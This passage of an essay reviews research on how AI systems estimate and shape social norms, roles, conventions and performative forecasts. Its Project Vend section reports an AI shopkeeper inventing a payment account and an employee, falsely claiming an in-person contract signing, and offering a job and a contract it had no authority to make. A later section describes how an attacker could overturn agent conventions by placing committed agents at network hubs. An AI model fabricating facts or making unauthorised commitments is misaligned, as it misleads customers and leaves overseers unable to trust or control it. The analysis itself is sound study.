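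The researchers asked GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, to estimate the average American rating for each scenario. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and were closer to the human averages than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. Participants could give only whole numbers, and when the researchers rounded GPT-4.5's estimates to match, they were still closer than the ratings of 553 participants. With the same rounding, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 96 to 99 per cent of participants.

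Some of the errors were large. People rated reading in church about 6.5, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 about 2.4. Gemini's estimate was also too low, while GPT-5's was too high. Strimling and colleagues suspect that participants were thinking of hymns and scripture, and that the models' low estimates reflected a more general idea of someone reading during a service. People rated mumbling at the movies 4, perhaps because it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema, but all four models' estimates were between 1 and 2.

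The models' errors tended to go in the same direction (pairwise correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.60), so asking a second model is a weaker check than asking an independent source. But particular mistakes can disappear in later models. GPT-4.5 underestimated the acceptability of waving to a friend in one's own room by 4.7 points, while the three later models were all within about 1.1 points.

The comparison with people is less fair than it looks, because the models had to predict the average rating while the participants gave their own opinions. Suppose everyone knew the average rating of a behaviour exactly, but their own opinions were spread around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. Their ratings would still be off by 1.6 points on average, more than twice GPT-4.5's error. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate appropriateness, they are largely reporting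 what they take the shared standard to be. That is partly true, but a person who disapproves of kissing in cinemas may know that most people don't mind.

The same research group later addressed this problem in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), in which 320 people and six models estimated American norms for the same 555 scenarios. The models still did better than most of the people, so the mismatch between the tasks cannot fully explain the earlier result. Combining human and model estimates worked better still.

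One explanation is that a language model resembles an opinion poll more than a person. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* treats models as aggregators that learn from text by a great many people and can come to represent the average contributor. That would make them good at averages and less useful where an average hides a division, as it did with the old banknotes. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, found enough disagreement within countries to doubt that one label can represent a nation's norms. They recommend comparing the full distribution of a model's answers with that of people's answers.

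### Norms in other societies

Newer models are much less reliable about how norms differ between countries. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating in a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, who judged 15 behaviours in 10 situations.

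The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real averages did. The models could also put societies in the wrong order, and across societies the correlation between estimated and measured ratings averaged only 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Within each society, the models' ratings of different scenarios varied more than people's did, so a general preference for middling numbers doesn't explain why their estimates differed too little between societies.

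The models did best on kissing and flirting and poorly on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. One possible reason is that people write more about cultural differences in behaviour they find vulgar. But Eriksson and colleagues compared only 15 behaviours, and they call this explanation provisional.

When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was the second-closest match. But these default ratings weren't especially close to what Americans in the survey had said.

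Asking the models in the local language helped only modestly. Algeria and Saudi Arabia made a good test because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the measured difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

About 70 per cent of the survey's respondents were students, and none of the samples was nationally representative. But students' averages were almost identical to those of all respondents, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy. A system advising a visitor to Algeria would do better to consult Algerians, or their writing, than to rely on a general impression.

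Acting well also requires more than estimating the average rating accurately. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, point out that people need to anticipate who will enforce a norm and how, since one offence may bring public shame and another imprisonment. A robot also has to apply norms to physical objects. Someone clearing a table who says "take that glass" probably means the empty one, but the request doesn't specify that. *Where Norms and References Collide* tests language models on requests that depend on such norms, and even the strongest had trouble.

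### Whether models flatten roles

Unlike manners, which apply to almost everybody, roles give certain people specific powers. A judge who says "I sentence you to ten years" changes the defendant's legal position, which a columnist cannot do by writing the same words. Ceresa and Ceresa (2026), in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, argue that language models blur this kind of difference because training to predict the next word treats a court ruling and a forum post about sentencing in the same way.

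Their evidence comes from the models' internal activity. They told a model to pretend to be a "communal" person in an everyday situation, such as a child falling over in a park, and then an "independent" person in the same situation. Using 100 such pairs, they found the direction in which the model's activity differed. They then gave the model 35 situations without assigning it a personality, and measured where its activity fell on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (communal).

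Llama-2-13b-chat scored −0.047 on this measure, which Ceresa and Ceresa call "role", and 0.707 on a similar measure of honesty. They also found low role scores in two other models, and conclude that developers have trained models to be honest without giving them a comparable grasp of civic life.

The probe compares two personalities, which is not what most people would mean by a role, and the researchers deliberately kept institutions and workplaces out of the situations. A low score might mean that the model's activity in the park looks more like that of an independent person than a communal one. It does not show whether the model can distinguish a judge's powers from a clerk's.

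The comparison with honesty is also doubtful. Ceresa and Ceresa warn that scores measured against different opposites are not directly comparable. The opposite of honesty is dishonesty, which is a fault, whereas independence is not a fault. Another part of their civic measure, which compares "accountable" with "independent", scored 0.810 on the same model, higher than honesty.

The researchers acknowledge that they measured internal structure and not behaviour, and that other models might differ. All three models date from 2023 or 2024 and are small by present standards, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a current system would treat a judge.

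Their paper contains a good idea for a more direct test. After a fight at school, a pupil asks what to do, a teacher asks how to record the incident, and the principal asks which punishments the district's policy permits. A researcher could have all three ask a model the same question, such as "Can I suspend him?", and supply the policy on who may suspend a pupil. A model that handles the roles correctly should give them different answers, and those answers should change if the policy is revised to give the power to somebody else.

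### Bribes and taxes in nine languages

People may find it more acceptable to break an official rule when the institution behind it works badly. For example, evading tax looks worse where taxes pay for hospitals than where officials steal them. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) tests whether a language carries traces of its speakers' experience of institutions, and whether those traces affect a model's moral judgements.

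In the first of two studies, six models were asked in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali, to rate the acceptability of acts such as paying an official informally for a permit. Contrary to the hypothesis, their answers varied no more between languages for these cases than for private dilemmas, such as whether to deceive a friend. The differences between languages also didn't reliably match differences in corruption, the rule of law and press freedom.

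Powdthavee suspected that when a dilemma named the institutional failure, the models gave a uniform response that developers had trained into them. The second study therefore added versions that left the state of the institution unclear. Answers to these ambiguous versions varied significantly more between languages than answers to the private dilemmas, but answers to the versions that named the failure did not.

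This is weaker support than it first appears. The main prediction was that ambiguous versions would produce more variation than explicit ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Across all nine languages, the variation under ambiguity also correlated only weakly with the quality of institutions (0.16). Leaving out Chinese raised the correlation to 0.52, but Powdthavee decided to do so only after seeing the data and says the result needs replication.

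The suggested explanation, that safety training suppresses differences between languages, also remains untested. Testing it would require comparing the same models before and after that training. Language is also an imperfect stand-in for institutions, since English speakers live under very different governments. Someone who wants an answer that fits Kenyan institutions would do better to say so than to rely on asking in Swahili.

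### Writing "counts as" rules into software

Before language models, programmers who wanted software to handle institutions usually wrote the rules by hand. Many borrowed Searle's formula for constitutive rules, "X counts as Y in context C". In a program for an online bookshop, they might write that transferring money counts as paying, that paying the marked price counts as buying the book, and that whoever buys a book owns it. If Bob transfers the marked price, the program derives that he owns the book and can list every step.

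King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, extended this approach to laws that govern other laws. In one case study, he translated the EU's Data Retention Directive, a set of data retention regulations and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights into formal rules, so that a computer can check whether the lower rules violate the higher ones. When they do, his system can look for the smallest changes that would make the lower ones comply.

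King also formalised rules for changing rules, such as the rule that a parliament's vote counts as enacting a law. These rules are hard to apply by hand because one change can affect whether the next is valid. Suppose a club votes in May that only members who have paid their fees may vote from June. If members who haven't paid then vote in July to abolish fees, the fees remain. A program that tracks the dates will get this right, even if everyone at the July meeting believes the motion passed.

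The great advantage is that the conclusions are predictable. A judge and a citizen who start from the same rules and facts will reach the same answer, and if they disagree, they can find the premise they don't share. A language model may give a correct answer about the club without this guarantee.

The programmer cannot foresee every situation. *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions* (Cunha, Hübner and de Brito, 2021) describes four software agents in a bookshop. Different programmers have given them the goals "have a book", "get a book", "obtenir a book" and "ter a book" ("obtenir" is French for "obtain", and "ter" is Portuguese for "have"). If the shop's rules mention only having a book, three of the agents will not infer that paying would achieve their goal. If the first agent then goes to a library, it will look for a way to pay and find none, because libraries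 lend books.

Their solution is to record what each status is for, so that an agent can look for any way to get a book, whether by payment or a library loan. This helps, but somebody still has to write down the purposes and how different words relate to them. Today's language models have little difficulty with such synonyms. These models have the greatest advantage in cases like Anscombe's debt for potatoes, where no programmer could write down every exception in advance.

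Some researchers still want explicit rules. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that nobody can extrapolate safely from a limited number of tests on a large neural network, so developers should surround it with a model of the world that people can understand and check. Worden thinks this model must cover the social world as well as the physical one, and that programmers should build it with symbolic methods or established software engineering.

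The two approaches could be combined, with a language model interpreting an untidy message and passing the facts to a program that applies the rules. But the program can apply the rules correctly and still reach a false conclusion if the language model gives it false information. For example, if the club's treasurer jokes about resigning and the language model reports a real resignation, the program will conclude that the club needs a new treasurer.

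### Offices that change hands

A person can lose an office without visibly changing. Under the US Constitution, a president's term ends at noon on 20 January. The outgoing president looks the same at 12:01 as at 11:59, but an order they sign at 12:01 has no force because they have lost their *standing*, the recognised authority to change an institutional fact. Similarly, a registrar who resigned yesterday cannot marry a couple today, even by saying all the right words.

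Language models can be wrong about who currently holds a role because their training text ends at some date. A model may have learned correctly who ran a company then and still be wrong about who runs it now. Suppose chief executives leave at random and stay for four years on average. The chance that the same person is still in charge is about 78 per cent after one year and 61 per cent after two. For an office with a fixed term, the chance may instead stay high for years and then fall sharply on a publicly known date.

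Currencies can change on a fixed date too. Bulgaria began to replace the lev with the euro on 1 January 2026, and a system whose information ended in 2024 would give the wrong currency unless it checked. Physical facts also go out of date, but passing a law can't change a fact like the melting point of copper.

Manners usually change more gradually than office-holders do. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) first reported the survey of 90 societies that Eriksson and colleagues used, and one of its main findings was that norms had become more permissive. A model that relied heavily on older books might therefore be a little too strict about nearly everything. It would be wrong about office-holders less often, but completely wrong when it was, because a person either is the treasurer or isn't.

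A system can reduce both kinds of error by attaching dates to what it reports. "She was the treasurer in March" remains true after she resigns. If a decision depends on who holds the office now, the system needs a current record, such as a company register, and should report if it can't get one.

### False claims of authority

A current record may not exist, or the person who supplies the information may be wrong or lying. Anthropic encountered several such problems when it let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's June 2025 report *Project Vend* describes the first month. Claude bought stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees and enjoyed trying to trick it.

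Some of its mistakes involved nonexistent institutional facts. It told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and discussed restocking with an invented employee of Andon Labs, the company that helped run the experiment. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. A physical check would have been enough to refute the visit, but showing that the employee didn't exist required knowing whom Andon Labs employed.

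According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025), newer Claude models were better at ordinary trading but still easy to mislead about authority. Anthropic had installed a second AI agent as the shop's chief executive and held a vote on its name. One employee persuaded the AI shopkeeper, without evidence, that a section of the company had backed a particular name. After another suggestion, the shopkeeper announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. The project's supervisors had to put the AI chief executive back in charge.

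The shopkeeper made two mistakes. It accepted a false report of the votes, and it treated a vote about a name as an election. Even if every employee had voted for the name, the vote would not have chosen a chief executive, because no rule gave it that function.

In another episode, an employee reported thefts from the shop, and the shopkeeper offered to pay the employee to work as a security guard. Someone else had to point out that the shopkeeper had no authority to hire anyone and that the proposed wage was below California's legal minimum. The shopkeeper and its chief executive were also ready to agree on a fixed price for a large quantity of onions to be delivered months later. A US law from 1958 bans such contracts, and both agents dropped the plan when an employee told them about it. The agents evidently understood what a job or a contract was, but they failed to check whether they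 had the power to create one.

Anthropic thinks many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made the agents behave like friends who want to be nice. Giving an agent a senior title did not solve this. The chief executive agent ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, and approved its requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Procedures helped more, such as making the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

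A similar procedure could apply to authority. Before acting on a claim that someone is in charge, an agent could look up who has the power to appoint that person and check with the appointer through a channel the claimant doesn't control. The agent should not skip this check because the claimant sounds confident or has many supporters. It also should not assume that its own title gives it every power a human manager with the same title would have.

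An AI system can make a job offer that leads to real employment if people have arranged for it to do so. Fortune (2026) reported in June that an AI agent called Luna had hired two full-time workers at a San Francisco shop. Their legal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. The shopkeeper in Anthropic's office could have made its offer in the same words, but no company behind it had agreed to employ anyone.

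## How AI systems make and change social facts

AI systems can change social facts even when nobody has given them the power to. In the simplest case, a group of AI systems develops a shared habit.

### Conventions among language models

Researchers use the *naming game* to study how people settle on a convention with nobody in charge. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play it. Each group consisted of 24 copies of one model. A program repeatedly paired two of them at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions but was not told that it belonged to a group.

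Early matches were rare because there were ten letters to choose from. Then one letter took over, and in three of the four models the whole group was using it by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the least advanced of the four, took longer. Groups of 200 agents reached agreement in a similar number of rounds.

Although the letters were equally good, groups settled on some much more often than others. In a version with only Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time on their first move, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance, yet groups tended to settle on M. The bias came from how agents reacted to failure. An agent that had played M when its partner played Q, and then Q when its partner played M, chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. An agent with the reverse history chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time, though the two rates would have been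 equal if agents had treated the letters alike.

Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers should test groups of agents as well as individuals, because a group can have a bias that its members lack. The members lacked the bias only in their first moves. Each agent's responses to past rounds were asymmetric, so a tester could also have found the bias by showing a single model a range of invented histories.

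The researchers then added agents that always used a rival letter. Once there were enough of these committed agents, all the others switched to it. The share required ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group had been using. Groups running on Llama 3.1 sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

The models' agreement might only reflect descriptions of such experiments in their training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the game to 14 models and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the same move after a match as the best strategy. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data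 leakage"*, answered that following this strategy rigidly would have prevented agreement, because different pairs match on different letters at first. Training data about the game also could not explain why committed agents were able to overturn the result.

That is a good reply to the objection that the models were following a script, but shared training can produce agreement more simply. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game on 12 models small enough for a single consumer graphics card. Conventions formed in ten of them. In five, both agents chose the first name on the list in each of the first twenty interactions. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent the list in a different order, as Flint Ashery and colleagues had done from the start, these models needed between 75 and 129 interactions to agree.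 They still settled on the same name as before, so they seem to have shared a preference for it. A standard simulation of agents with no such preference needed about 2,000 interactions.

These groups are also a poor guide to how many people it takes to change a human custom. In a 2018 experiment with human volunteers, committed minorities succeeded once they made up between 21 and 25 per cent of the group. Bin Tareaf could estimate a tipping point for seven models. It was 20 per cent for two of them and at least 30 per cent for the other five.

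In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other, which is not true of most real systems. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated networks of up to 100,000 agents. The agents followed response patterns that an earlier study had extracted from four models. When each agent had only four fixed neighbours, agreement could take 12 times as long as in well-mixed groups, where any agent can meet any other. Occasionally the network also changed which option won. Agents based on GPT-4o, choosing between "she" and "he", always settled on "she" in well-mixed groups of 10,000, but on "he" 95 per cent of the time when each had four neighbours.

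The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention can depend on where they are in the network. In the most uneven network, where a few hubs had many connections, the median share was 16 per cent when the agents were placed at random, 35 per cent when they occupied the least connected positions, and 3 per cent when they occupied the hubs. An attacker might therefore be able to change a convention among AI agents by adding some committed agents in well-connected positions, without hacking any of the existing ones.

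### Whether the models have conventions in Lewis's sense

The agents conform, and another letter would have worked just as well, so their behavior meets two of Lewis's conditions for a convention. It is harder to show that the agents have the expectations, preferences and common knowledge he also requires.

The prompt described the game in the third person and asked which action "Player 1" should choose. Flint Ashery and colleagues say this cast the model as an outside observer predicting the next round. Such an observer may well have an expectation about Player 2. But when the researchers later asked various models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, the models always answered one player. An agent that doesn't know the group exists can't expect it to conform, so the convention isn't common knowledge either.

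The agents' preference for points is also doubtful, because it was simply written into the prompt. One of Bin Tareaf's variations rewarded mismatches instead of matches, and this did not reverse the finding that conventions form. If agents keep agreeing when agreement loses them points, a preference for points cannot explain their agreement.

Human volunteers might fail part of this test too, because nobody in the original laboratory experiment could see the whole group, though some participants guessed that their partners were changing. Millikan's account fits both cases better because it relies on precedent instead of shared knowledge, and an agent that repeats whatever last produced a match is following a precedent. The instant agreements in Bin Tareaf's study don't fit even this account, unless the precedent is in the training text. They are more like Lewis's example of a village where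 every household happens to bake on Saturdays.

Someone who only needs to predict the group may not need to know whether its agents follow precedent or have a built-in preference for one name until something changes. A few partners that keep using another name can get agents that follow precedent to switch, whereas agents with a built-in preference may drift back to the name they prefer.

People also wrote the rules under which these agreements formed, and such rules can matter as much as the choice of model. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, gave four AI buyers and four AI sellers the same goods to trade under five sets of market rules. The agents achieved on average 88.6 per cent of the largest possible total gain when they submitted sealed bids to a central exchange, but only 56.4 per cent when they had to bargain in random pairs.

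### Looping effects

People often care how others classify them, and unlike quarks, they change in response. Experts then have to revise the classification to fit them. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this cycle a *looping effect*.

Multiple personality disorder is one of Hacking's main examples. Cosmos Institute's *Making and Breaking Human Kinds* recounts that psychiatrists formally defined the diagnosis in the 1980s and later replaced it with dissociative identity disorder. In between, patients and therapists learned what the condition was supposed to look like. According to Hacking, early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17, and clinicians had come to expect many personalities.

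An AI system can enter such a loop by giving people labels. Suppose a user describes an argument with a partner, and a chatbot replies that the user has an "avoidant attachment style". The user may start to behave accordingly, tell friends about the label and write about it online. Developers may then train a later model on those posts, making it even more likely to use the label.

Beyer (2025), in *Social Construction in the Age of AI*, argues that language models both classify and are classified in these loops. People classify them as virtual therapists, companions or partners, and those categories develop along with users' habits, companies' decisions and what the models can do. Beyer thinks the models differ from search engines and social media algorithms as classifiers because they can discuss the categories they use and adapt them to a situation. The argument is meant to be pragmatic.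 Like Dennett's intentional stance, it relies on what the systems observably do, without assuming that they are conscious.

Fellows (2023), in *Making Up a Mimic*, takes nearly the opposite view of AI tools. Fellows calls them "mimics" because they are indifferent to how we classify them but designed to seem responsive. On this view, talking to a mimic differs from talking to a person and often slows human looping. For example, a model trained mainly on older text could keep using a label that the people it describes have already rejected.

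Language models can change a category by repeating it to millions of people, or by choosing one label where human advisers would have offered several. This is true even if, as a related objection holds, the models only relay categories that people invented. The "attachment style" in the example, for instance, came from psychologists. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares the models to earlier means of passing on what other people know, and points out that many of those technologies transformed societies.

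Beyer's two claims therefore need different evidence. Showing that models act as classifiers only requires evidence that people change in response to the models' labels, whether or not the models understand or care about those labels. It is less clear whether being classified changes a model. A person may behave differently after a diagnosis because of what it means to them, whereas a model's settings usually change only when developers retrain it. Barrie and Törnberg note that scientific descriptions can shape language models, since papers about human behaviour end up in their training data. This is a feedback loop, but it depends on which text developers choose, so Beyer's description of models as *direct* participants seems too strong when the models are the ones being classified.

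### Forecasts that help make themselves true

Numerical predictions can have the same kind of effect as labels. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is called performative because saying it makes a promise instead of describing one.

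In ordinary machine learning, developers look for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed body of data, but here the data depend on the model. Let *θ* stand for a model's settings, and D(*θ*) for the pattern of cases and outcomes that results when people use that model. A model *θ*\* is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a smaller average error on D(*θ*\*), the data its own use produces. A developer who retrained it on those data would get the same model again.

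Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does, and that there is only one, if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *ε* measures how strongly the world reacts to the model. If the model's settings move by a certain distance, the data shift by at most *ε* times that distance. A large *γ* means the error rises steeply as the settings move away from the best ones. A large *β* means a small change in the settings or the data can greatly change the slope of the error. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so the distance shrinks towards zero if *εβ*/*γ* is below 1. When a model forecasts a single number and the error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, *β* and *γ* are both 2, so the condition is *ε* < 1.

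Suppose a town launches its own currency, and a website forecasts the share of shops that will accept it. A fifth of the shops would accept it whatever the forecast, and each 10 percentage points in the forecast lead another 6 per cent of shops to accept it. The actual share is then 0.2 + 0.6*θ*, where *θ* is the forecast, so *ε* is 0.6. Each month the website uses the latest observed share as its next forecast.

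| Month | Forecast | Shops that then accept the currency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 32% |
| 2 | 32% | 39.2% |
| 3 | 39.2% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 43.5% | 46.1% |
| Eventually | 50% | 50% |

The error in the website's forecast shrinks by 40 per cent a month, and the forecast settles at 50 per cent. Exactly half of shops then accept the currency, as forecast, although only 20 per cent would have accepted it if the website had forecast zero.

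Now suppose that shops react more strongly, so that the share is 1.5*θ* − 0.2, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of 100 per cent. A forecast of 40 per cent would still be right, but retraining will not reach it unless it starts there. If the website first forecasts 41 per cent, the share will be 41.5 per cent, then 42.25 after retraining, and eventually every shop will accept the currency. Starting at 39 per cent leads to 38.5, then 37.75, and eventually zero. Forecasts of zero and 100 per cent would both be accurate, because issuing either one would make it true.

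So accuracy alone does not show that a forecaster has discovered an existing social fact. Unlike a forecast of tomorrow's rainfall, the website's forecast may influence what it predicts. The website could test this by withholding the forecast from some comparable towns and seeing whether their shops behave differently.

The best-known real example is a formula for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites work on it by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo. Traders used the formula, and their trading brought market prices closer to it. MacKenzie distinguishes this from weaker cases, in which people use a model but it has no effect, or it affects them but doesn't make the world resemble it. The resemblance also may not last. After the stock market crash of 1987, option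 prices moved away from the formula again.

Advice about manners could work the same way. If a language model wrongly tells millions of people that some behaviour is rude, and enough of them stop doing it, the behaviour may become rude.

A stable model may not be the best one available. Perdomo and colleagues define a *performatively optimal* model as the one with the smallest error when each model is judged on the data it would produce. Their example is a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, but the same numbers could describe two groups of borrowers. Suppose 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other would repay if the bank's score had no effect, and each point by which a group's score is above or below 50 moves its repayment rate 0.2 percentage points in the same direction. The stable model predicts 75 and 25 per cent, which match the actual rates. The optimal model predicts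 about 83 and 17 per cent, while the actual rates are about 77 and 23. Its predictions are less accurate for each group's rate, but the average squared error over individual borrowers is smaller, because moving the two repayment rates further apart makes each borrower easier to predict.

A developer who only wants to reduce error may therefore have a reason to make some borrowers default more often. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adds that a firm with enough influence can use predictions to steer people towards what is profitable for it. Aiming for a stable model is not always safe either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where retraining reliably converges on a stable model with the largest error of any available model, when each is judged on the data it produces.

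Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing if a published forecast puts the chance of many Covid cases above 50%. In the example, cases are certain to be few with distancing and many without it. A high forecast is therefore wrong because it leads the government to impose distancing, and a low forecast is wrong because the government doesn't act. The forecaster can avoid this problem with a conditional forecast, which predicts few cases if the government imposes distancing and many if it doesn't. Both predictions can be correct however anyone responds to them.

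The basic theory also leaves out the effect of past experience, which is important for social facts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory assumes the world reacts to each model as if it were the first anyone had used. A town whose currency has already collapsed once would probably respond differently to the next forecast. Some later versions of the theory allow for this kind of memory.

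### AI systems in official roles

Besides influencing behaviour through forecasts, an AI system can change what people owe by making official decisions. Suppose an insurer's rules let its AI system approve claims of up to £5,000. The system approves a £3,000 claim for a damaged roof without any employee reviewing the case. The insurer is then committed to paying, just as if a human claims handler had approved the claim.

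The case for saying that the system holds a role is that, within the insurer, its approval changes the same facts as a human's would. A critic may object that approving something requires an intention, which a machine may not have. But a registrar can marry a couple while thinking about something else, so a decision can take effect without much going on in the official's mind. The critic may also object that official decisions belong to a practice governed by norms, and that a machine is not subject to norms. The £5,000 limit does apply to the system as much as to a human handler, but this reply is less convincing than the first, because being subject to a norm may also mean having to answer for breaking it.

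Defenders of such roles can point out that it is awkward to count either all machines or none as members of an organisation. Counting every machine that contributes would make the office printer a member, while counting none would leave a company that delegates most of its decisions to AI with almost no members. A middle position is to count only systems whose role gives them the power to make commitments on the company's behalf, which includes the claims system and excludes the printer.

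The opposing view is that people's acceptance alone creates these social facts. The insurer's managers made the rule, customers and courts recognise it, and the system is no more an official than a rubber stamp is. Timaite and Castelle (2025) defend a broader version of this view in *Agents Without Agency*. They argue that agency emerges from social interactions rather than being a property inside a system, and that it can vary with the observer and the legal setting. They also warn that calling AI models agents may help companies shift blame onto the models.

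On Epstein's distinction between grounds and anchors, each side is partly right. People's acceptance anchors the rule that the system's approvals bind the insurer, but the rule does not determine which claims succeed. The approval of this particular roof claim is part of what grounds the debt, and nobody at the insurer accepted or even considered it. A rubber stamp also takes part in approvals, but a person always decides where to use it, whereas the claims system may itself have to judge whether the damage was sudden or gradual, on evidence that no one else has read.

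A Singapore case illustrates both points. In 2017, after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, and in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to do so. The trades were binding contracts even though no human had agreed to them individually. But in deciding whether a mistake should cancel them, the judges looked at what the programmer had known, because the programs had no knowledge of their own.

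Holding a role does not make a system responsible in every sense. If the claims system wrongly rejects a widow's claim, the insurer can pay compensation, but the system can't pay, apologise or be ashamed. Some philosophers think a group can deserve blame only if enough of the people in the relevant positions can deserve it too. On that view, an insurer that handed every decision to AI might still owe money, with hardly anyone left to blame. So Timaite and Castelle's warning still applies even if they are wrong about roles.

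An official title can also mislead when a person holds the role but the system makes the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a German credit agency that calculated scores and left the decisions to banks. It held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision about a person if the bank draws strongly on it. A claims handler who approves whatever the system recommends still has the power to decide, but anyone predicting which claims will succeed would need to study the system.

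If AI agents negotiate with each other on behalf of insurers and builders, a convention among them could affect what people are owed. The agents might settle on treating a certain kind of roof damage as "storm damage", much as the agents in the naming game settled on a letter. Courts sometimes interpret the words of a contract by the usual practice of a trade. A judge might then have to decide whether a practice counts as the usual practice of the trade if only machines have followed it and no person has noticed it.

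## Whether a convention gives an artificial agent a reason to comply

If the judge decides that the machines' practice counts, the insurer owes money for that kind of roof damage, and any system that forecasts payouts should allow for it. But an agent that knows a practice exists still has to decide whether to follow it.

Suppose an AI agent books restaurants for Maria, who likes to decide at the last minute where to eat. It has reserved tables at three places for Saturday. People in her city cancel tables they won't use and think badly of anyone who doesn't, but the restaurants charge no fee and can't find out who held several tables at once. The agent may know all this and still need a reason to cancel the two spare bookings because, as Hume pointed out, statements about what *is* the case do not by themselves imply what anyone *ought* to do.

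### Seeing a rule from outside and from inside

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart described two ways of looking at a rule. An observer who takes the *external point of view* records what people do and how they treat those who do otherwise. After watching a traffic light for a while, this observer can treat red as a sign that cars will probably stop, as dark clouds are a sign of rain. Drivers who take the *internal point of view* treat red as a reason to stop and to criticise anyone who doesn't, including themselves.

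Hart also described people who reject their society's rules and pay attention to them only when breaking them is likely to bring punishment. They might say "I was obliged to do it", as a robbery victim might after handing over a wallet, but not "I had an obligation". People can accept a rule out of habit or long-term self-interest, without morally approving of it or feeling bound by it. An artificial agent might therefore count as accepting a rule if it consistently used the rule to judge its own conduct and that of others.

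*Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, similarly distinguishes normative competence from normative compliance. *Normative competence* is the ability to achieve goals in a community by anticipating and avoiding its sanctions. *Normative compliance* is keeping to the community's rules even when nobody is likely to punish a violation. The essay measures compliance by *sanction regret*, which is how many more punishable acts an agent commits than a fully compliant agent would, with later acts counting for less. If Maria's agent leaves two table bookings uncancelled every Saturday for ten weeks and no restaurant ever complains, its regret is still 20 before any discount, but its competence is unaffected because the violations bring no sanctions.

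### Standards that classify and standards that bind

An agent can accept a rule without having a good reason to accept it. A chess player who moves a bishop like a rook because a gunman demands it has still made an illegal move, but had a better reason to break the rule than to follow it. Anyone can also invent a rule, such as that every restaurant booking should be in a name beginning with a vowel. Maria's bookings violate that rule, but this gives no one a reason to change them.

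In 1972, the philosopher Philippa Foot used etiquette to argue that moral rules might not give everyone a reason to follow them. An old rule of etiquette requires a third-person reply to an invitation written in the third person. The rule applies even to people who think it silly, but this doesn't show that they have any reason to follow it. On her view, a man who cares nothing for others acts wrongly by moral standards, but he may likewise have no reason to change. Her argument conflicted with Kant's view that moral requirements bind every rational being, whatever it wants, and Foot later gave up her 1972 position.

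If Foot was right in 1972, an artificial agent has a reason to follow a norm only if doing so serves something it cares about, so its developers would have to give it the relevant aims. On Kant's view, a rational agent would have moral reasons whatever its developers had trained it to want, but it might ignore them, as people do. Either way, developers can't assume that an agent will behave well just because it has a reason to.

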